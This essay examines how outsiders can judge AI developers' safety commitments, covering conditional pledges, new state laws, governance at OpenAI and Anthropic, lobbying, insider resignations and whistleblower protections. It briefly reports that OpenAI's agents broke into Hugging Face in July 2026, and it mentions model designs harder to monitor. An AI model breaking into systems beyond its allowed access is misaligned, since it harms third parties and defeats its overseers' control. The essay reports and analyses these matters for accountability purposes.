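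With enough conditions like these, safeguards across the industry can weaken without any company breaching its commitments. If a small developer released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI could announce that it was relaxing one requirement, DeepMind could then cite two companies with weaker safeguards, and Meta's threshold would change automatically. OpenAI's condition is the easiest of the three to monitor because the company has promised to announce any use of it.

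The usual defense of conditional pledges is that leaving an unrealistic promise in place would be worse, because it gives a company a reason to deceive itself about its models. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 new models are dangerous. Under a strict promise to pause, managers are so anxious to avoid a pause that they clear 10 of the 20 and hold back the other 10. Without the promise, they assess the models more honestly, clear only 2, and publish warnings about the other 18. If they release those 18 anyway, the public is better informed but faces 20 dangerous models instead of 10. Dropping the promise reduces the number of dangerous releases only if the company voluntarily holds back more than 10 of the 18.

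If the company would have abandoned its promise as soon as a pause became necessary, the promise prevented nothing, and dropping it is an improvement. This is close to Karnofsky's view, since he doubts that such a policy would make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. The defense therefore works best for companies that would have broken the promise, which are the ones an observer should trust least. It also does not excuse making the promise. Anthropic told the public in 2023 that it would plan its finances around a possible pause, so it can hardly say that the cost of pausing came as a surprise.

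### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Several governments have made some of these promises enforceable. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so the publicity of a lawsuit may deter it more than the fine.

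These laws mostly let developers decide what their frameworks contain. California treats breaches and undisclosed changes as violations but permits disclosed revisions and escape clauses. The law also makes it riskier for developers to put ambitious promises in writing. Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework for its legal duties and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so an observer has to check which of its promises a court could enforce.

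The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they are meeting their binding duties under the AI Act to assess and reduce severe risks. A company that signs the code agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it set in advance. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

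Before these laws, accusations that a developer had broken a promise usually ended in disputes over wording. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating an international safety commitment because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but did not publish a detailed safety report until about a month later. Google had called the March version experimental and said it was keeping its commitments.

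In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under California's law, alleging that OpenAI had violated its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high, and its framework seemed to require safeguards against misbehavior by any model with that rating. The company replied that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, that it had no evidence that this one could, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

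Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. If regulators instead interpreted ambiguous safety frameworks in the developer's favor, a company would risk less by publishing a vague framework than a precise one.

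## Governance structure and leadership statements in corporate and court records

Someone at a developer has to decide whether a safety promise applies, and whether to keep it when that is expensive. Governance is meant to give at least one person or body both the power to stop a dangerous project and a motive to do so. A safety team that can only give advice does not meet this standard, because it cannot stop a project. Neither do directors who can stop the project but would each lose a fortune by doing so.

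An observer can ask four questions about any developer:

- Who can halt a release?
- Who can override that person?
- Who appoints the board?
- Who profits if the project goes ahead?

Outsiders can usually answer the last two questions from corporate filings. The first two depend on internal rules and on whether people follow them under pressure. Outsiders tend to learn this only from a crisis or a lawsuit, and OpenAI has had both.

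### OpenAI's board crisis

In 2023, OpenAI's safety governance was, on paper, among the strongest in the industry. A nonprofit controlled the business, and the nonprofit's board owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors. The company capped investors' profits. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

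OpenAI's formal structure showed that the board could dismiss Altman, but not that he would return. The directors had the legal power to replace him but could not run the company without its staff. An observer would have forecast the outcome better by asking who stood to profit. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Money may not have been their main reason for supporting Altman, since the board also refused to explain its decision.

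The crisis over Altman's dismissal is an imperfect test of OpenAI's governance structure, because the directors were not trying to stop a particular model. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

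Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Keach Hagey reported one case in the *Wall Street Journal*, in which Altman told directors that a safety panel had approved three features of GPT-4, and Toner found that it had approved only one. If these accounts are accurate, the board's loss of trust was partly about the safety information it received. Directors who cannot rely on the chief executive's reports will not know when to use their power.

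### What the Musk lawsuit disclosed and decided

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and now runs a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a business. The case made private papers and sworn testimony public.

Sutskever testified that he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He had considered seeking Altman's removal for at least a year, but waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. So although the board had the power to dismiss Altman, for much of that time it probably lacked the votes, which an organization chart would not have shown. The memo is weaker evidence about Altman himself, because Sutskever relied heavily on material from one colleague.

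The court also released parts of a journal kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2017 he wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and then switched to a commercial form three months later, their statement would have been a lie. OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers took such entries out of context. Other documents show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his control. The documents on both sides suggest that by 2017, six years before the board crisis, the founders regarded the nonprofit form as negotiable. They had announced OpenAI less than two years earlier, in December 2015, as a nonprofit that would work for humanity's benefit without needing to make money.

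In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. An observer learns more from the documents in the case than from the verdict, although opposing lawyers chose which ones to emphasize.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI had restructured by the time of the trial. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft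 received about 27%. The restructuring also removed the caps on profit.

The attorneys general obtained some real protections. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a release, and directors must set shareholders' interests aside when deciding questions of safety and security. But when the change took effect, the foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members, so in most disputes the foundation's directors would have to overrule decisions they had made as directors of the company. The exception was Zico Kolter, the chairman of the safety committee, who sat only on the foundation's board.

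OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the results of dangerous-capability tests and recommends what to do. Under the company's framework, leaders make the decision and the board's safety committee can reverse it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the advisory group. Most companies let executives overrule their advisers, so the power alone is weak evidence of recklessness. Using it often, or just before a deadline, would be much stronger evidence, as it was when Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers the night before the Challenger launch. This warning sign would be far more useful if OpenAI published each override with its reasons.

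The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. It recommends clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and independent audits. DeepMind may have an effective way to halt deployments that it has not described, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does, and an employee with a serious concern may not know whom to tell.

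### Anthropic's trust and its share offering

Anthropic designed its governance to avoid depending on investors' goodwill. In 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a body of five trustees who had no financial stake in Anthropic and would eventually elect most of its directors. The trust could, for example, make sure executives had reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of trying above all to be first to market.

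The company sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the law required it to describe its structure in detail. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

| Holder | Class | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
| The seven co-founders jointly | F | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect the other three directors | None |
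| Public shareholders, and founders' own shares | A | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | N | None on general matters | Yes |
| Employees other than the founders | E | Certain limited matters | None |

This arrangement gives outside investors very little formal influence. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the offering, before a small dilution. Neither can vote those shares on general matters. Some of Anthropic's suppliers do have contractual rights over when it can draw on promised financing. Those rights could give the suppliers leverage, as Microsoft had at OpenAI without a board seat, though Zinner notes that having them doesn't show that anyone has used them to apply pressure.

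The trust has weaker protection against Anthropic's own founders and staff. In 2023 the company said that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the 2026 filing that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. An alliance of executives and staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 without a formal vote, and at Anthropic such an alliance would have a legal way to overrule the trust.

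The trust could elect four of the seven directors, but its majority has also been less solid in practice than on paper. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) pointed out that one director elected by the trustees had resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty in early October. The trustees had therefore chosen three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

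One of the trustees, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests he had been lenient, but a trustee who could later take a well-paid job at the company is not entirely disinterested. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, while the four in October 2026 were a global health executive, a national security analyst, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

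Anthropic's trust works slowly. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, the company called the trust a check on how it develops and deploys AI. But the IPO filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, so to stop a release planned for next week, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them in time. The board does have a safety and risk committee, though, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its two members, both of whom appear to be directors elected by the trust.

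Each of Anthropic's founders holds about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to donate 80% of that wealth, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the closing price on November 20, a founder's shares were worth about $21 billion, so about $4 billion would remain after the donation. The pledge reduces the founders' financial motive to go ahead with a dangerous model but does not remove it.

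Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The offering both raised and lowered that cost. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $1.4 billion a week, whether or not the company releases anything. But it also expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering, enough to cover about twenty months of payments at that rate. A long pause would be painful, but the company could not easily claim that it couldn't afford one.

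### What leaders say and what their companies lobby for

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The same month Altman urged American senators to create an agency that would license powerful models.

The companies' later lobbying was less consistent with these warnings. In 2024 OpenAI and Google opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue over serious harm. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Brockman became one of the main funders of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that campaigns against candidates who favor strict state laws on AI. A company can sincerely fear AI and still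 object to a badly written bill, but it should be able to name a binding rule it supports that would impose a real burden on it.

Musk's record is inconsistent in a different way. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause and also incorporated xAI. He later supported Senate Bill 1047 even though it would have applied to xAI, so his lobbying matched his warnings. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company.

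The institute concluded that the reassuring messages from leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It also examined recent statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis in favor of being able to pause. All of them made a pause conditional on well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that everyone could verify. None specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. Someone who believes that pausing alone achieves nothing might honestly set such conditions, but the conditions also let a company endorse a pause with little risk of having to carry one out.

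The institute campaigns for slower AI development, so it is not a neutral judge of how companies lobby. Its conclusion is still easier to check than most claims about safety culture, because bills, letters to legislators and political donations are largely public.

Anthropic was not among the three developers, and its record is mixed. It asked California's legislators to weaken parts of Senate Bill 1047, including penalties that could apply before any harm occurred, and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It endorsed Senate Bill 53 in 2025 and gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports regulating AI. The endorsement and the donation are stronger evidence of sincerity than a speech, although regulation can also benefit a company that already meets most of its requirements.

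When a company offers shares to the public, outsiders can compare its prospectus with its other statements. Investors can sue over false claims in a prospectus, which discourages unjustified reassurance. But a company that has disclosed a risk is harder to sue when the risk comes true, so it also has a reason to include warnings. Anthropic's filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz found that it covered the subject briefly and played down the danger. The same filing described AI capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. When leaders describe a conflict between speed and safety to the public but not to investors, an observer should ask which description guides their decisions.

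### Whether warning of catastrophe is a bad sign

Leaders who talk most about catastrophe may understand the danger best, but they may also be the most reckless, because recklessness requires knowing about the risk and their public warnings show that they know.

Suppose that 40 of 100 developers understand the danger and warn about it, while the other 60 do neither. Half of the 40 take every reasonable precaution, and the other half go ahead without doing so. Hearing a warning raises the chance that a developer is reckless from 20% to 50%, and raises the chance that the developer is informed and careful by the same amount. None of the silent developers in this example are reckless, but only because they don't understand the danger, and their systems may be just as dangerous. Real companies can also know about a risk and keep quiet, as Boeing did.

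A warning therefore shows that a leader is informed, but an observer needs other evidence to judge whether the leader is careful. The Future of Life Institute gave its lowest grade to Mistral, a French developer whose leaders play down extreme risks, and its highest to Anthropic, whose leaders often discuss them. This is some evidence that outspoken developers are not the least careful. But the institute also gives credit for discussing extreme risks, so its grades partly measure outspokenness itself.

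Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), makes a more demanding argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. He is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that competitors would build it less safely. But he believes anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By this standard, a leader's warnings mean little unless the company uses its money and influence to try to end the race to build AI.

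### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the most prominent accusation of this kind, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has quietly weakened its pledges. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and describes its pursuit of power as reckless.

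The organizers' charge that Anthropic is racing has the most support. In Mowshowitz's reading of the company's own filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to make AI that builds better AI, and it warns that it will lose to rivals if it does not succeed. The charge that Anthropic "quietly" dropped its promise to pause is less fair, because the company announced the change in February, although it had publicized some earlier changes less clearly. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) reports that the organizers also accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. This is accurate for parts of Senate Bill 1047 but leaves out the company's support for Senate Bill 53.

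The signatories include Nobel laureates, AI safety researchers, a co-founder of xAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and so presumably does not object to racing itself. Their number and variety show that distrust of Anthropic's image is widespread, but are weak evidence about its safeguards, since few signatories have seen them and some have competing interests. At least four signatories have ties to the index that ranked Anthropic first. Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jason Van Beek hold senior positions at the institute that publishes it, and David Krueger was one of its graders. Signing is consistent with that ranking, because the most careful company may still not be careful enough.

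Anthropic had answered a similar charge in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy. These measures are relevant evidence of care, and the comparison with competitors is probably accurate. But the response does not address the main accusation, that Anthropic makes the race faster.

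The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports the critics on that question, because extra competitors increase the danger in the model. But it does not cover a competitor that cares more about safety than the others, as Anthropic says it does.

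## Departures and other testimony from insiders

Employees know things that a company's charter and filings leave out, such as whether managers listen to the safety team in the week before a release. When an employee leaves and publicly explains why, outsiders get evidence that didn't come from the company itself. The quality of this evidence varies widely, because some insiders mostly report their fears rather than what they saw.

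### What five insiders said

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which was supposed to benefit from the company's pledge of computing power. He resigned in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He also wrote that his team had struggled for months to get enough computing power. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

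Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In June 2024 he told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft denied that the test had used GPT-4, and OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record.

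Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no example from Anthropic. The company told CNN that it was grateful for his research and that he had not been its head of safety.

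Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on safety. His criticism was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such AI. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

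Two people still working at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed the company was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for making superintelligent AI safe. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that neither company replied immediately, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

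David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2026, he called its culture broken. He argued that OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay along with OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backups that catch human errors. It also notes that OpenAI had recently canceled a model over safety problems found in testing and stopped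 training its most advanced models. Those decisions are evidence of care, even if they came after the failures Robinson described.

### Why counting departures misleads

Five resignations get the same amount of press coverage whatever the size of the team. But five departures in a year would be 25% of a 20-person safety team at one company and 2.5% of a 200-person team at another. Whether either loss is unusual depends on how many people would have left anyway.

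SignalFire, a venture capital firm, published some of the few available retention figures in 2025. It estimated that 80% of Anthropic's new hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, these estimates imply that 10.6% leave Anthropic each year and 18.1% leave OpenAI. The table applies both rates to the invented teams.

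| Yearly turnover | Expected exits from 20 | Expected exits from 200 | Chance of five or more exits from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6%, as at Anthropic | 2.1 | 21 | 5% |
| 18.1%, as at OpenAI | 3.6 | 36 | 29% |

Five exits from the small team would be surprising at Anthropic's rate but fairly ordinary at OpenAI's, while five from the large team would be remarkably few at either rate. The calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to leave, but often they don't, since staff may follow a respected manager who leaves. SignalFire's figures also cover all kinds of employees, and safety researchers may leave at a different rate.

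Former employees can estimate the size of a safety team, which outsiders rarely know. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told *Fortune* that the number of people at OpenAI working on long-term AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. At OpenAI's normal turnover rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year, so ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for losing 14. But Kokotajlo had left in April, so he must have learned about some of these exits secondhand.

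People also leave for reasons unrelated to danger. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning. He could have moved out of ambition or because he expected more support there for the same work, and a count of departures doesn't distinguish between these motives.

Employees who criticize a company as they leave may be objecting to quite different things. In February 2026 Tech Brew counted at least four senior people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week, several with public statements. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* covers some of the same news. One researcher had quit because advertising in ChatGPT might manipulate users. OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica; the company accused her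 of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". An engineer had posted that he finally felt AI's existential threat, apparently with job losses in mind, but KFGO doesn't report that he left. Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned the following month over the company's deal with the Pentagon while expressing "deep respect" for Altman and the team. Only the executive's case might bear directly on whether OpenAI overrides its safety staff, and the facts are in dispute.

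Team closures are similarly hard to interpret. After dissolving the superalignment team, OpenAI closed its AGI readiness team in October 2024, when its leader Miles Brundage left, and its mission alignment team in February 2026. Brundage, who was also first author on the auditing proposal cited earlier, wrote as he left that neither the world nor any leading developer was ready for AGI. OpenAI moved many members of these teams to other departments. Placing safety researchers with the engineers who build the models can improve safety, but a company can also do this to get rid of a group that had the standing to object.

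Counting departures also rewards developers such as xAI, which seems to have few safety researchers who could resign.

### What makes testimony informative

Departing employees' statements are better evidence than the number of departures, particularly when the employees had direct knowledge. Robinson, who wrote 12 safety reports, almost certainly knew what tests had found and how much time the company allowed for them. Leike would have known whether OpenAI gave his team the chips it asked for. Coxon could describe how the people around him thought about the danger. However, he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and his prediction that it would cut corners was an inference from competition that an outsider could also have made.

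Specific claims are more useful than general ones because someone can check them. Kokotajlo named a product, a country and a missing approval, so Microsoft's records could prove him right or wrong. Sharma's letter contained no claim as specific, although he was well placed to know how Anthropic built its safeguards.

An insider who gives something up is more likely to be sincere. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticized both companies and accused OpenAI's staff of not having deeply absorbed what was at stake. Kokotajlo risked more. He refused to sign an exit agreement, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. But people who take such risks can still be wrong, as Stockton Rush was when he trusted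 his life to the Titan submersible and died when it imploded.

Agreement between witnesses helps most when each learned the facts separately. Six former employees who all heard the same rumor should count as one witness. Hubinger, Marks and Coxon probably reached their views on extinction partly by reading the same arguments, so their agreement adds little to the evidence that AI will kill everyone. It is much stronger evidence of what people at Anthropic believe. Recklessness requires knowing about a risk, and their statements help establish that knowledge. But all three could be right about the risk even if the company was doing everything it reasonably could.

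Worry about extinction is also too common to distinguish one developer from another. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, and at 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Outsiders therefore learn less from an employee who reports that colleagues fear catastrophe than from one who reports that a manager canceled a test.

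### Which warnings later events supported

Kokotajlo has the best record of the five. After the *Times* published his account, Microsoft reversed its denial and acknowledged that the test in India had included an early version of GPT-4, without the joint board's approval. Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that an OpenAI director had learned about the test from an employee in a hallway. Documents also confirmed Kokotajlo's account of the exit agreement. His larger fear, that OpenAI would behave irresponsibly near AGI, is harder to assess because people still disagree about what would count as irresponsible.

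The evidence for Leike's complaint about computing power is good but not entirely independent, because the people who backed it in *Fortune* were familiar with his team and may have shared its grievances. His broader claim about safety culture gained support when Robinson, who had a different job and stayed more than two years longer, reached a similar conclusion.

Sharma did not predict in his letter that Anthropic would drop its promise to pause, though it did so about two weeks after he resigned and he may have known that the change was coming. His warning was too general to be credited as successful, because it would have seemed to fit almost any bad news that followed.

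Coxon and Robinson spoke after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and their predictions of worse failures remain untested. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is slight evidence against Coxon's expectation that a company in a race would cut corners, though his resignation may have added to the pressure to delay.

| Insider | Direct knowledge of the main claim | Checkable detail | Known cost of leaving | Support from later events |
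|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Strong | Moderate | A senior post, though he soon had another | Good on computing power |
| Kokotajlo | Mixed | Strong | Expected to lose most of his family's wealth | Strong on the India test and exit terms |
| Sharma | Unclear | Weak | Not public | Too vague to judge |
| Coxon | Strong on staff beliefs, weak on cut corners | Moderate | Unvested Anthropic shares | Colleagues confirmed the beliefs; prediction untested |
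| Robinson | Strong | Moderate | Not public | Prediction untested |

These are five of the most publicized cases, so they can't show how often insiders' warnings come true. The press rarely covers mistaken insiders with dull complaints or accurate insiders who keep quiet.

### What keeps insiders quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement prohibited departing employees from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologized, but said that he hadn't known about the threat and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. Within days, OpenAI released most former employees from the ban.

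Suppose ten people leave a company with serious concerns and nine sign such an agreement. Outsiders hear one complaint, and the company can call that person an isolated malcontent. The scarcity of public criticism from former OpenAI staff in 2023 was therefore very weak evidence that they had nothing to criticize.

Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. It admitted this in July 2024 and told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns. Since October 2024, it has promised in its scaling policy not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage people from raising such concerns publicly.

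Employees may stay quiet for financial reasons even when no contract clause requires it. Those at a private company usually need its permission to sell their shares, so they have reason to stay on good terms with it even after they leave. Anthropic has had less of this control over its staff since its shares began trading in November 2026, but they can now see from the daily share price what a public warning might cost them and their colleagues.

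The fear of dismissal is harder for outsiders to assess, because a careful company also has to fire people who leak secrets. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal.

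A larger dispute began around October 1, 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). In an open letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied giving the press a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

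Their accounts of the individual cases are specific:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI had blamed the way he communicated with METR but had given no details and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehavior. He said that he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from what he shared.
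- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She said that the IT department had failed to remove her access when she asked, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reports that OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued access for outside evaluators.

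The public evidence does not show who is right. The two sides seem to agree that some contacts with outsiders took place but disagree about whether the rules allowed them. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while they worked on it. If so, the company should have found it easy to warn them first, unless it had evidence of something worse. An independent reviewer with access to the evidence could settle much of this.

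Dismissals like these can silence other employees even if OpenAI is telling the truth. A researcher who hears that colleagues lost their jobs after talking to METR, but doesn't know exactly what they did wrong, may stop talking to METR. Outsiders would then hear fewer complaints and might conclude that the company had become safer. By contrast, Hubinger wrote under his own name that his employer, Anthropic, had no plan for its central problem. That is a modestly good sign about Anthropic, although a senior researcher probably risks less by being candid than a new one does.

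### Whistleblowing policies and the law

Legal protection for insiders has improved since 2024, but it mostly covers reports to authorities and managers rather than to the public. The table compares the main protections.

| Source of protection | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53, since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
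| European Union whistleblower rules, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Employees, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public only in limited cases |
| American securities law | Employees, including those at private companies | Deception of investors and related violations | The Securities and Exchange Commission |
| OpenAI's policy, published in October 2024 | Staff | Safety, legal and ethical concerns | Managers, a hotline or regulators |
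| Anthropic's scaling policy | Staff | Possible breaches of the policy | An anonymous internal channel |

The California act also requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously, to update them every month, and to pass their reports to senior officers and directors every quarter. This could stop a middle manager from suppressing a warning. But the act might not have protected Coxon, since he trained models and did not manage safety risks. It also does not list outside evaluators or journalists among those to whom an employee can safely disclose information, so it offers little help to someone in Korbak's position whose employer objects to how he spoke to METR.

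Much of what worries insiders is also legal. A company can race its competitors, underfund its safety team and release a model after two days of testing without violating any statute. The danger clause in the California act partly covers this gap, but the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, and a general fear of superintelligence probably wouldn't qualify. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect AI workers in every state, including contractors, and stop employers from making them sign these rights away.

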